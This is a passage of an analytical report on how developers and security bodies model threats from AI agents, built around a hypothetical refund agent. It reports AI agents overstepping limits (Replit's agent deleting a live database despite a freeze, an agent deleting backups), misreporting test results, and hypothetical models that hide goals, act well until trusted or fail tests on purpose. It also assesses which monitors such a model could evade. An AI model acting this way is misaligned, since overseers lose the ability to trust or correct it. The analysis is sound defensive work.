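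OWASP has also begun to go beyond advice. In September 2026 it announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation. The standard is for runtime enforcement, which means applying rules to an agent's actions while it works.

### Threats without an attacker

OWASP's guides for agents contain its clearest warnings about the model itself. In *Agentic AI*, OWASP asks developers six questions about an agent: whether it chooses its own steps, relies on stored memory, acts through tools, depends on authentication, needs people to take part, and works with other agents. Each "yes" gives the developer a group of threats to review. The refund agent chooses its steps, uses tools and logs in to the payment company, so its developer would review at least three groups.

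The guide lists 17 threats, T1 to T17. In its summary table, 15 of the descriptions involve an attack, or an agent or component that is malicious or compromised. One of the other two, T8, is about actions that nobody can trace because the logs are poor.

The remaining threat, T7 or "Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors", covers agents that take harmful or forbidden actions because they reason deceptively or misread their goals. It therefore includes both overreaching and adversarial models. OWASP distinguishes T7 from prompt injection because the behaviour arises "without direct malicious input", and from hallucination because it comes from the model's more advanced reasoning and is more than a random error. OWASP describes the threat as "at an early stage" and adds that Anthropic and OpenAI have published some work on it.

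A few pages later, OWASP describes T7 differently, as occurring when attackers exploit prompt injection or the model's tendency to get round constraints. Two of the three worked examples involve an attacker. In one, an attacker's email makes an office assistant send out private data while giving the user a normal summary. In another, an attacker exploits an expense system's goal of processing claims quickly. In the third, which has no attacker, an agent running a home security system approves suspicious visitors because it puts the user's convenience ahead of safety.

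A developer who read only the office example would conclude that T7 is prompt injection with a cover story and would screen emails to protect the application. That screening would not affect the home security agent.

The guide's five T7 scenarios are closer to the first definition, since none mentions an attacker, but some are weaker evidence than others. One describes a military drone that reportedly treated its operator's order to abort as an obstacle to the mission. The US Air Force officer who told that story in 2023 later said it was a thought experiment and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation. OWASP also lists a relevant real case, in which Replit's coding agent deleted a database and produced false test results, under supply chain attacks instead of T7.

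Developers could also easily misread the term "rogue agent". OWASP's threat T13, "Rogue Agents in Multi-Agent Systems", covers malicious or compromised agents, whether an adversary introduces them deliberately or they come from compromised components. In one scenario, a compromised agent in a financial system hides a malicious instruction in its output, and the other agents pass it on as they read one another's work. In this report's terms, T13 is about tampered and steerable models.

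OWASP published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Its tenth entry, ASI10, "Rogue Agents", covers both compromised and misaligned agents, though summaries disagree about which it means. The definition begins with malicious or compromised agents, but the entry deals with what an agent does after it departs from its task, whatever the cause. In one example, an agent that nobody has compromised is told to reduce cloud costs and overreaches by deleting the company's backups. The entry also includes agents that appear to comply while pursuing hidden goals, which is close to an adversarial model.

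### What six cyber agencies add

In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance for organisations that build, sell or use agents. The other five were the US agencies CISA and NSA and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

The agencies treat the agent's own behaviour as a category of risk, alongside privileges, poor configuration, the connections between components, and accountability. They illustrate goal misalignment with an agent that is meant to keep a system running as much as possible and turns off security updates to avoid restarts. They write, under deceptive behaviour, that some AI systems have given false information or hidden their abilities and intentions. They warn that an agent might misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown, or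 find a security flaw and conceal it. They also say agents may behave differently when someone is evaluating them.

This is a plainer statement than OWASP's, because the agencies discuss malicious exploitation separately. Like T13, though, their entry on rogue agents is about compromised ones. Their longer scenarios also describe familiar dangers. In the one for behaviour risks, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because it has permission to. None of the five scenarios shows an agent deceiving anyone on its own initiative. A team that relied on these scenarios would prepare for attackers, mistakes and bad configuration.

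The agencies' most demanding advice to organisations is never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also suggest considering whether a simpler solution would work, or whether the task needs doing at all.

The refund agent probably fails this test, because it reads customers' addresses and moves money. The shop could have the agent sort tickets by subject, with names and addresses removed, and leave refunds to staff, but it would lose most of the benefit. The agencies advise classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and how easily someone can reverse them, but they set no threshold for "low-risk". They also explain how to approve high-stakes actions and isolate high-risk agents, which suggests they expect many organisations to use agents for riskier tasks than they recommend.

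### Which safeguards would work against an adversarial model?

A model under an attacker's control can do almost anything an adversarial model could, but only where the attacker's text reaches it. Restricting what the model can do therefore works against both. Safeguards that check for the attacker's text or for outside interference won't detect a model that is acting adversarially on its own.

The table applies that test to safeguards that OWASP or the six agencies recommend. Neither OWASP nor the agencies sort their advice this way, so the judgements are inferences from how each safeguard works.

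| Safeguard | Against a steerable model | Against an adversarial model |
|---|---|---|
| Filter inputs for planted instructions | Stops some attacks | No effect |
| Tell the model which instructions take priority | Helps, but attackers can get round it | Works only if the model chooses to obey |
| Remove tools and permissions, and enforce limits in other systems | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
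| Give each agent a signed identity and check that its code is unmodified | Stops impostors, but not a genuine agent that reads planted text | No effect, because the agent is genuine |
| Have a person approve high-impact actions | Works if the person can see what the agent is about to do | Works if the person also has evidence that the model did not write |
| Have a second agent check the first | Helps if the planted text does not sway both | Weak if both use the same model |
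| Keep logs that the agent cannot change | Helps staff trace the attack | Stops the agent from erasing its tracks |
| Test the agent before release | Finds some of the wording that works | Weak if the model can recognise a test |
| Give the agent more freedom as it proves reliable | Exposes common failures while little is at stake | May reward a model that waits |

The value of human approval depends heavily on how it is set up. OWASP recommends AI-written summaries that explain each decision, to reduce reviewer fatigue. These save time when they are accurate but, like the agent's own log, are poor evidence if the model's output might be deliberately misleading. The shop's own code should therefore show reviewers the order record and the customer's photo next to the summary.

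The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when to ask for approval. Elsewhere they recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. That is sensible for a fallible model that can detect its own uncertainty, but an adversarial model could never report uncertainty.

OWASP's playbook for T7 has a similar gap. It tells developers to track how often an agent asks to change its goals, since repeated requests may be a sign of manipulation, but an agent that is hiding a goal has no need to ask. It also recommends logs that nobody can alter, which would help whatever the agent's motive.

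A second agent is a weak check on the first if both use the same model. Mend.io, which sells independent checking, also warns of this. The agencies recommend that agents approve one another's actions when the stakes are moderate, and that a person be added when the stakes are high, but they do not say that the agents should run on different models.

A few of the agencies' recommendations do suit a model that hides things. The agencies advise operators to look for differences between what an agent says it intends and what it does, and to compare its reports with system logs through several independent monitors. Suppose the refund agent reports 180 refunds of $50, or $9,000, while the payment code has recorded 230, or $11,500. The comparison would reveal the problem even though both totals are below the daily cap of $15,000.

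The comparison fails if the agent reports all 230 refunds but gives false reasons for 50 of them. Staff would then have to check a random sample against the customers' photos. A sample of 20 would miss all 50 bad refunds less than 1% of the time. If the agent made only one bad refund among 181, a sample of the same size would find it on about one day in nine. Sampling therefore exposes large frauds quickly but takes much longer to find small ones. It also depends on the photos being genuine and the shop's code picking the sample.

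Tests are harder to make reliable, because a model may behave differently when it recognises one. The agencies recommend varying test conditions, including timing and whether other agents are present, to make tests harder to recognise. They also tell operators to assess regularly whether an agent could get past its guardrails, monitors and human reviewers. This is more useful than checking whether the agent normally behaves, because it shows which safeguards would fail if the agent stopped behaving. But a model could deliberately fail the assessment to seem harmless, so its failure is weak evidence that the safeguards are strong.

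Gradual deployment, which the agencies also recommend, has the same problem over a longer period. The shop might start with a $5 limit on each refund and raise it to $50 after a month without trouble. At 10,000 tickets a day, the shop would by then have 300,000 examples of the agent's work, which is strong evidence about ordinary mistakes. But an adversarial model could produce the same record by behaving well until the limit rises. The shop can reasonably use the agent's record to set the limit on each refund, but it should set the daily cap by how much it can afford to lose.

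## What do developers themselves assume, and what does their choice of tools show?

Most developers in recent surveys trust a model only under certain conditions, above all when they can check its work. Agent builders say they prioritize reliable output over security, and they address both mainly by restricting what an agent can do. Developers who direct coding agents often write their restrictions as instructions to the model, which it might not follow. None of the surveys or interview studies described below reports asking whether a model might work against its developer of its own accord, so they don't show how many developers think it could.

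### Trust among people who use AI tools

The largest survey is the *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. It mostly covers people who use AI in their own work, whether or not they build products on a model. Of its 30,903 respondents, 14,304 answered a question about how much they trust the output of AI tools or agents in their workflow.

| Answer | Share |
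|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow reports that 87% of respondents express some trust, compared with 31% in 2025, but the answer options changed between the two surveys, so the figures do not show that trust nearly tripled. The 87% combines four answers and includes people who trust a model only after checking its work, who might have chosen a sceptical answer in 2025.

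The most common answer suits a programmer who reads the code a model writes before using it. It is harder to apply to the refund agent, which handles 10,000 tickets a day. A developer who trusts only what is easy to verify would have to automate the checks, for example by having the payment code compare each refund with the order.

About 93% of the 13,945 people who answered a related question said source attribution, or being told where an answer came from, was at least somewhat important. Attribution helps expose a fallible model's errors, because staff can look for the refund rule it cites and find that no such rule exists. It helps less with a steerable model, because if an outsider has planted a false rule in the refund policy, the agent can cite the policy accurately and still pay the wrong person.

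According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), developers who use AI in their work mainly use it to generate code in areas they know (67%) and to debug (61%). Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems. Stack Overflow takes this as a sign that developers keep AI away from production systems. That may be true, but many programmers never operate such systems, and the figures do not separate them from those who do and choose not to use AI for it.

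The respondents are also not a random sample. Our World in Data points out that frequent Stack Overflow visitors are more likely to see the survey, so it may not represent developers in general.

Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports on a smaller poll about agents, run in late April 2026 with 1,100 developers and other professionals. In that poll, 60% said they block agents from making system changes without approval, and 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own. Use of agents at work had risen to 59%, from 31% in the 2025 survey. Over the same period, the share who strongly agreed that accuracy was a barrier to using agents fell from 57% to 47%, and the share who strongly agreed that security was a barrier fell from 56% to 44%.

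These answers do not show what respondents expect to go wrong. A developer might insist on approving changes because the agent makes mistakes, or because somebody could plant instructions in a file it reads. "Security" could equally refer to the risk that the agent sends private code to its provider.

### What people who build agents say

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, studied people who build agents. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses. Of the respondents, 294 said they had helped build at least one agent. The main analysis uses the 86 whose systems were in production or a pilot.

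Every question was optional, so some results come from few people. Only 29 respondents with deployed agents ranked the challenges they faced. Eleven of them (38%) put core technical performance first, a category that includes reliability and speed, and one put transparency and governance first. The ranking doesn't separately measure how much builders worry about attackers, because Pan and colleagues put security in the same category as testing and integration with older systems.

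The interviews are more informative on this point. Teams said they gave quality and correctness priority over security, and that much of their security came from how they had designed the system:

- Six teams let the agent read but not change anything. One of these agents investigates outages and proposes repairs, which engineers then carry out.
- Three teams ran the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its actions cannot affect live systems. One tests the agent's code changes in a copy of the real system and merges them only after software has checked them.
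- One team put its own simplified interface between the agent and the production tools, so that the agent could not see or reach their inner workings.
- One team gave the agent the same access rights as the person using it. The agent could still get round them when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

Many builders also limit how long an agent works alone. Among 60 deployed agents in the survey, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, the developers had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. Teams said they limited steps because of the complexity of the problem, unpredictable planning and delay. These reasons concern a fallible model, but the limits would also restrict a steerable or adversarial one, as would the read-only access.

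Of the 31 respondents who described how they evaluated deployed agents, 74% relied on human review and 52% used another model as a judge. All the interviewed teams that used a model judge combined it with human review. Some sent experts the answers that the judge scored as low-confidence and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. The random sample matters most if the model might be deceptive, because a misleading answer could look as convincing as an honest one.

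Developers placed more trust in the companies that supply their models. Of the respondents who described their agents' data, 69% said the agents retrieved confidential or sensitive information. Interviewed teams protected this information through contracts that forbid the provider from training on users' data. Such a contract gives a developer legal recourse but does not ensure that the model handles the data correctly.

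Pan and colleagues recruited mainly through their own networks and events for people interested in agents, and most of the teams they interviewed were in the Americas. The sample therefore favours teams that already had a working agent and could talk about it. The last interview took place in November 2025, and some teams may have loosened their limits since then as models improved.

### Threat modelling and security operations

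There is much less direct evidence about how developers write threat models. The seven developers who rated three methods for Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues judged whether each method had identified important threats, suggested clear remedies and revealed threats they would otherwise have missed. They also described what would have to change before they could adopt each method. These questions concern how useful the methods are, so they do not measure how many developers write threat models or what those developers assume about the language model.

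People who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks, have discussed their assumptions in more detail. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 of them across 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Most participants used language models in their security work, and some had helped to deploy tools based on these models. They are not a sample of application developers, and their work gives them more reason than most to think about attackers.

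Most of the developers blamed failures on something outside the model. About half attributed invented answers to missing context, such as information about a customer's systems. In one case, a model kept flagging encrypted overnight backups as possible data theft because it had not been given the information that they were routine.

The interviewers asked everyone to assess five risks: invented information, bias, declining performance over time, excessive reliance on the model and data leaks. Excessive reliance received the highest ratings in almost all the interviews. One participant expected colleagues to gradually stop reviewing a model's work after it had performed well for a while: "they skip the review, because it's easier, right?"

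Thurner and colleagues deliberately left prompt injection and data poisoning off the list because they wanted to discuss the consequences of using a model, not particular attacks. Many participants raised these attacks anyway. Some also saw the model as an attractive target because it can reach a large share of a company's data. The security staff who raised further dangers thus thought of outsiders manipulating or poisoning the model without being prompted by the interviewer.

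### The question missing from the surveys

None of these studies reports asking whether a model might act against its developer. Stack Overflow's trust question does not distinguish between reasons for distrust, so a respondent who fears sabotage would choose the same answer, "low-risk tasks only", as one who expects errors in arithmetic. Pan and colleagues' published outline of 11 interview topics includes evaluation, security requirements and who suffers if the agent fails, but not whether the model could have aims of its own. Thurner and colleagues' five risks do not include this possibility either.

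Surveys by software vendors do not fill the gap, and they are weaker evidence because the sponsor often sells a remedy for the problem it asks about. Sonar's *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* (2026) draws on responses from more than 1,100 developers and reports that faster code generation has not produced the large productivity gains many expected. Sonar sells tools that check code, so it benefits if readers conclude that checking limits their productivity. Temporal's *State of Development 2026* (2026) surveyed 550 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Britain about how they use agents, where deployments break down and how their work is changing. Temporal sells infrastructure for running agents, so it has an interest in reporting breakdowns.

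Developers' silence on the subject is therefore weak evidence either way. They may never have considered an adversarial model, or they may have considered it and found no survey option that matched their view. It is also hard to show that the idea is spreading, because no earlier survey provides a baseline.

### What guardrails, testing tools and sandboxes can catch

A developer's tools suggest which failures the developer expects. Guardrails screen a model's inputs, outputs or actions while the application runs. Testing tools send the model difficult or hostile inputs before release. Sandboxes limit what an agent's actions can affect. The table compares five well-known open-source projects with sandboxes in general, and its last two columns are inferences from how each one works.

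| Tool | What it could do for the refund agent | Main target | What it could easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails, from the chipmaker NVIDIA | Apply the developer's rules to tickets, retrieved documents, tool calls and replies | Steerable and fallible models | Harmful actions that break none of the rules |
| LlamaFirewall, from Meta | Screen text for planted instructions, and check the agent's reasoning for signs that its goal has changed | Steerable models | A harmful plan that the visible reasoning leaves out |
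| garak, from NVIDIA | Send a library of known attacks and examine the replies | Steerable models, and some errors | Attacks that are not in the library |
| PyRIT, from Microsoft | Automate attacks, including conversations that adapt to the agent's replies | Steerable models | Failures that need no hostile input |
| promptfoo | Run the developer's own test cases and generated attacks against the application | Fallible and steerable models | Behaviour that appears only outside tests |
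| Sandboxes | Keep code that the agent runs away from the shop's real systems | Harmful actions, whatever the cause | Refunds that the agent makes through a tool it may use |

None of the five open-source projects mainly targets tampered models, and a test would expose tampering only by chance. Other tools, such as ModelScan, look for malicious code in model files that developers download. These scanners cannot help a developer who rents a model and never receives its files. They also won't find a trigger trained into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

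LlamaFirewall comes closest to checking whether a model has departed from its task. Its AlignmentCheck component uses another language model to read an agent's reasoning and judge whether the agent is still pursuing the user's goal. Suppose a customer asks where a parcel is, and a planted sentence leads the agent to start planning a refund to a different account. The check could catch this plan without recognising the planted sentence. It might also catch an overreaching agent that openly plans to split a large refund into small ones.

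How well the checking model works against an adversarial agent depends on what the agent reveals in its reasoning. An agent that hid its aim could write an innocent explanation and then issue the same refund. Some providers also return only a summary of a model's reasoning, so the checking model may have little to read.

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) groups this kind of check with other output guardrails, which inspect an agent's replies and tool calls before they take effect. Some compare the agent's behaviour with what the user intended, while others enforce privacy rules or company policies. Input and output guardrails both raise false alarms and miss real problems, partly because the line between safe and unsafe text is often unclear. Output guardrails take more time and computing power than input guardrails because they cannot start until the model has produced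 something to check.

False alarms can make an accurate guardrail expensive to run. Suppose planted instructions cause one bad refund every two days, and an output guardrail catches all of them but also wrongly stops the agent on 1% of other tickets. At about 10,000 tickets a day, staff would have to review about 100 innocent cases daily, or 200 for every bad refund prevented. A developer may leave out the guardrail because of that cost, so its absence doesn't show that the developer trusts the model.

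### Counting the developers who use these tools

Download counts exaggerate how many teams use a tool in production, because package registries record each download without showing what happens next. If one team's automated tests install garak afresh for each of 40 code changes a day, they add 14,600 downloads in a year. A student who tries the tool once also adds to the total. Counting the projects that list a package as a dependency leaves out the repeated downloads, but it includes abandoned experiments and misses private code.

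Pan and colleagues came across this problem with agent frameworks, which are ready-made code for building agents. About 61% of the deployed agents in their survey used one, but only three of the 20 teams they interviewed did. Two teams had started with a framework such as CrewAI and replaced it with their own code before going into production. Their early downloads would still count toward the framework's total.

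Download counts can also miss safeguards that teams write themselves. Seventeen of the 20 teams had built their agents in-house, and some companies' security policies forbid certain outside libraries. A refund limit in a team's own payment code, for example, is a strong safeguard that would not appear in any registry.

In Stack Overflow's April 2026 poll, 5% of respondents had used the testing tool promptfoo in the past year and 15% wanted to, according to a chart description. The chart covers 34 tools for monitoring, prompts and evaluation, but not garak, PyRIT, NeMo Guardrails or LlamaFirewall. The 5% is uncertain because the poll's published figures for the coding assistant GitHub Copilot conflict. The chart descriptions give 41% as the share who had used it in the past year, while the article's text gives 61% for the past six months. Both cannot be right for the same group of people,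 since anyone who used it in the past six months also used it in the past year.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents that companies offer to consumers, developers and businesses. It found documentation of sandboxing or similar isolation for nine of them, mainly coding and browser agents. It found no documented guardrails for nine agents. Some companies may have safeguards they do not describe, so these figures are better evidence of what a customer can learn than of how the products work.

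The index also found that consumer agents come with built-in guardrails, while platforms for building agents leave guardrails to the customer. Of 13 agents for businesses, seven came with instructions for setting up guardrails but no mention of sandboxing. A developer who builds the refund agent on such a platform could assume that the vendor has supplied protections, while the vendor expects the developer to add them.

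The index also found no information about third-party tests for 23 of the 30 agents, and no internal safety results for 25. Developers choosing among these products often have little basis for trust apart from their own tests.

### Security rules in instruction files

Instruction files are more direct evidence of what developers tell an agent. These text files, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, sit beside a project's code and give a coding agent standing instructions. *Agent READMEs* (Li and Kashiwa, 2025) studied 2,303 such files from 1,925 public repositories. Test procedures appeared in 75.9%, implementation details in 70.8% and security in only 14.8%.

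Developers who left security out of their instruction files may still have distrusted their agents. Some may have restricted the agent through its settings, which a study of instruction files would not cover. Security content can also be about the software, such as a reminder to check what users type into a form, and such content does not show whether the developer fears the agent. Li and Kashiwa take security content in this second sense, and interpret the low figure as a lack of guidance on making agent-written code secure.

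Yan (2026) asked in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* whether anything could enforce the security rules that developers write. The study extracted 4,661 lines or sentences containing words such as "must" or "never" from 481 public CLAUDE.md files, which instruct Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. A language model classified 870 of them as security rules and compared each with the controls that Claude Code already offers, such as a setting that blocks a particular command. Two security practitioners independently checked a sample of 180.

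Only about 4% to 16% of the rules had a matching control, depending on how closely the control had to fit. A developer who writes "Never run npm publish", a command that releases software to the public, can also block that command in the settings. "Never commit secrets or tokens" has no equivalent setting, because the built-in controls can match commands and file locations but cannot detect whether text is a password. The developer would have to add another tool, such as a scanner for secrets.

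Yan checked whether a suitable control existed, not whether the developer had switched it on, so the share of rules that a built-in control actually enforced may have been even lower. Some developers may have added their own scanners or scripts, which the study did not count. The extraction method found only about two thirds of the security rules in a sample that a practitioner read in full, and the files came from search results that GitHub had ranked by relevance. Many rules depend on what a piece of text means, which a fixed control cannot judge, and that explanation probably holds for other files even if the exact percentage does not.

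A file looks the same whether or not anything enforces its rules. Yan points out that developers get an error message when their code fails to compile, but no response when they write an unenforceable rule.

Written rules do have some effect, but on their own they depend on the model following them. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites tests of ContextCov, a system that turns rules in AGENTS.md into checks outside the model. Agents complied in 67.0% of cases when they received the rules only as text and in 88.3% when the checks were in place.

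An agent also cannot follow a rule it has not read. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* describes a study by Yang, He and Zhou of open-source projects that set rules for contributions made with AI. Without a reminder, agents opened the policy file in 12 of 347 runs. Some also reported that all tests had passed when they had not run a corresponding check. These reports would mislead a developer who relied on them, even if the agents did not intend to deceive.

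### How practice differs from stated belief

Developers often build stronger safeguards than their stated worries require. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed restricted their agents mainly to make them reliable, but an agent with read-only access cannot issue a wrongful refund, whether by mistake or because of an attack. OWASP's voters may be thinking of attackers when they rank prompt injection first, but a team that never considers prompt injection can end up with much the same design as one that does.

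Many programmers tell Stack Overflow that they trust a model only when they can check it, yet many instruction files rely on the model to follow security rules that no built-in control enforces. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), which draws on authorised attempts to break into agent systems, describes a similar pattern in applications. It finds that developers often leave security to the model, through vaguely worded prompts, or to users who cannot fully judge the risks, but it gives no count of how often. It proposes ready-made protection, such as a secure sandbox that a developer can add with a simple call, so that safety does not depend on every developer becoming an expert in prompt injection.

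All but one of the security operations staff in Thurner and colleagues' study distrusted the companies that provide language models, and almost all believed that running models on their own premises would largely solve data leaks. Yet 19 of the 25 reported using commercial cloud models in their centres. Nearly all proposed giving models relevant documents to reduce invented answers, but only one mentioned doing so. Competitive pressure partly explains this, since many participants felt they had little choice about adopting the technology.

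A developer's reason for a safeguard affects how long it lasts. Suppose the shop requires staff to approve every refund because the agent gets one ticket in 1,000 wrong, or ten a day. A better model then cuts the rate to one in 100,000, or one every ten days. If mistakes were the only concern, the shop could reasonably stop requiring approval. But planted instructions would still produce a wrongful refund every two days, unless the new model was also harder to steer. A developer who had recorded both reasons in the threat model would know that the better model had removed only one of them.

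## What do incident reports show about the cause of failures?

The best-documented incidents show models making mistakes, following outsiders' instructions and, in several serious cases from 2026, pursuing a task in ways nobody had allowed. All of the cases below can be explained without assuming the model was adversarial. But incident reports don't reliably show how common each cause is, because most describe what went wrong in more detail than why it happened.

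### What practitioners fear and what databases record

OWASP's 2026 list offers the largest comparison of practitioners' beliefs with recorded incidents. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement alone. Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that for this edition the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It then built classifiers to assign each report to a type of risk, and 6,639 of the reports had enough detail to be classified.

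OWASP gave the practitioners' vote three quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter. The project's leaders did not want one noisy year of data to override the judgement of hundreds of people. They say a quarter is still enough to move an entry when the vote and the incident data differ widely.

The practitioner vote and the incident counts differed widely on two risks. Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, misinformation was near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incidents, the largest gap on the list.

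Excessive agency ranked near the top in both the vote and the incidents. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls it the risk on which the two match most clearly. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* makes the same claim in one place, but elsewhere lists sensitive information disclosure as the only entry on which they fully match.

The weighting may not fully explain why prompt injection stayed first. If OWASP had taken a weighted average of ranks, a risk ranked first in the vote and eleventh by incidents would score 3.5 (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11). Any risk ranked third in both would score 3 and finish higher. Prompt injection's place therefore depends on how OWASP converted votes and incident counts into scores, and perhaps on how much it discounted its low incident count.

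A developer also learns little about causes from the agreement on excessive agency. OWASP's definition covers any cause, so a report that the refund agent paid the wrong person could go under excessive agency whether the agent misread an order, obeyed a planted instruction or pursued an aim of its own. None of the ten categories is for a model that breaks its developer's rules unprompted, so the count cannot show how often that happens.

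Some people who interpret the figures have a commercial interest in them. In *The hardest AI security problems...*, Constantin (2026) notes that Wilson is chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam and advises readers to keep both of his roles in mind.

### Why does prompt injection rarely appear in the record?

OWASP attributes the low number of recorded injection exploits to companies' efforts to prevent them. Infosecurity Magazine quotes this passage from OWASP's list: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database."

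Defences probably do keep attacks out at some companies. Two simple measures blocked most of the attacks in the trial by Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz. But the vast majority of the agent code that Leath and Huang scanned had almost no checks, and if attackers were trying hard, those applications should be producing incidents. Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, which is hard to reconcile with effective defences.

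The defences might also work by limiting what a manipulated model can do. An agent that can only read a database may follow a planted instruction without causing any harm worth reporting. Many of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had built such limits.

Under-reporting could also produce the same low count. Suppose 1,000 shops ran refund agents like the one described earlier, and each lost one $50 refund to a planted instruction every two days. Attackers would succeed 182,500 times a year. Each shop would probably write off its losses as ordinary refund fraud, and none of the thefts would appear in a vulnerability database.

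Vulnerability databases mainly list flaws in products that many customers use. A company that finds a flaw in its own in-house agent can fix it without telling anyone, and most of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed had built their agents in-house. MIT, which publishes a timeline based on the AI Incident Database, warns that this database of AI harms has some sampling bias because it relies on voluntary reports.

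New reporting rules will fill only part of the gap. Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours. Constantin points out that the act covers products, not how a company deploys an agent. A flaw in a widely sold agent platform could therefore lead to a report, while a company that gave its own agent too much access might have nothing to report.

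The sorting may also undercount prompt injection attacks. When a planted email makes an assistant reveal private data, prompt injection causes the disclosure. If OWASP's classifiers chose one category for each report, some of these cases would count only as disclosure. Another 1,075 reports, or 14%, had too little detail to classify.

The meaning of "incident" affects the count as well. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset, includes real attacks alongside newly disclosed flaws, researchers' demonstrations and the findings of people hired to test a system. It also has an entry for each type of attack in the testing tool garak. Many of the 7,725 entries it held in June 2026 therefore describe something that could happen but has not necessarily harmed anyone. OWASP may have applied different rules, but any collection that draws on vulnerability databases will contain flaws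 that nobody has exploited.

Prompt injection may also be a smaller risk than practitioners fear. Attackers may have easier ways to steal money or data, and few may have targeted language models so far. The incident record cannot rule this out, because the databases would look much the same whether attackers had never tried planting instructions for refund agents or 1,000 shops were losing money to such attacks without reporting it.

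OWASP's explanation is also hard to disprove, because OWASP takes a low count as a sign that defences work, while a high count would have confirmed the danger. A better test would count both attempted and successful attacks on applications that attract similar attackers but have different defences. If undefended applications suffered few losses despite many attempts, the risk would be smaller than practitioners think. If nobody had tried to attack them, losses would stay low only until attackers became interested.

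### Why misinformation ranks higher in the record than in the vote

Misinformation is easier to notice than prompt injection, which partly explains the gap between the two in incident reports. A customer who is given an invented refund rule can check it against the published policy and complain, but a planted instruction may be visible only to the attacker.

The misinformation category may also include cases that don't involve a developer's model failing. For example, a database of AI harms is likely to contain fake videos of politicians, which a classifier could reasonably file under misinformation even though the person who made the video got the output they wanted.

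Incident reports are still useful to developers who think mainly about attackers, because they show failures that no attacker caused. OWASP argues that a wrong answer now often becomes a wrong action, because applications pass a model's output directly to tools. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* gives the example of a coding assistant that reports a nonexistent critical flaw, which an engineer then spends three hours looking for. A filter for planted instructions would not prevent this kind of failure, because it happens without them.

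### Four failures in products

Individual cases give better evidence about causes than the totals, because investigators or users have described what happened step by step. The four cases below are from 2025 and involve products in use at the time.

In April 2025 some customers of the code editor Cursor found that they could not stay logged in on more than one computer. When they wrote to the company, a language model answering as a support agent called Sam told them that a new policy allowed one device per subscription. The model had invented the policy. Some customers cancelled their subscriptions before Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder, corrected the reply and apologised. The model's error reached customers because Cursor had let the model answer first-line emails without a person checking the replies, on the assumption that a wrong answer would do little damage.

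EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. Researchers at Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025. An attacker could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. If the employee later asked a question that led Copilot to retrieve that email, Copilot's reply could leak confidential data to the attacker without the employee clicking anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers and said no customers had been affected.

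Planted instructions could steer Copilot, and Microsoft knew that such attacks were possible. It already had a filter for them, but the filter did not catch the researchers' email. The design relied heavily on that filter, because Copilot read strangers' emails together with private documents and its replies could send data outside the company. EchoLeak also illustrates the counting problem, because it has an entry in the public vulnerability databases but no known victim.

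In July 2025 an outsider got a change into the code of the Amazon Q extension, which adds Amazon's coding agent to a popular code editor. The change added an instruction for the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources, and Amazon shipped it in an official release. People had installed the extension more than 900,000 times, but Amazon said that an error in the added code stopped it from running and that no customer had lost anything.

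The outsider caused the failure by tampering with the software around the model, not the model itself. Amazon had assumed that only approved changes could enter a release, and developers who installed the extension had assumed that an official release was safe. Screening every email and document for planted instructions would not have caught this one, because it arrived as part of the tool. Only a bug in the outsider's code prevented the damage, so the outcome is not evidence that Amazon's safeguards worked.

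The Replit case had no outside attacker. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no changes without permission, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he did. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would separate development databases from live ones.

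Lemkin had assumed that the agent would follow a written instruction, and Replit had let the agent change an application's live data while it was still developing the application. It is less clear why the agent deleted the data. It may have misjudged what a command would do, which would make it fallible, or it may have knowingly broken the freeze to fix a problem, which would make it overreaching. The agent later wrote, when asked, that it had panicked, but the same model generated that explanation and Lemkin could not check it.

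### Models that entered real systems during tests

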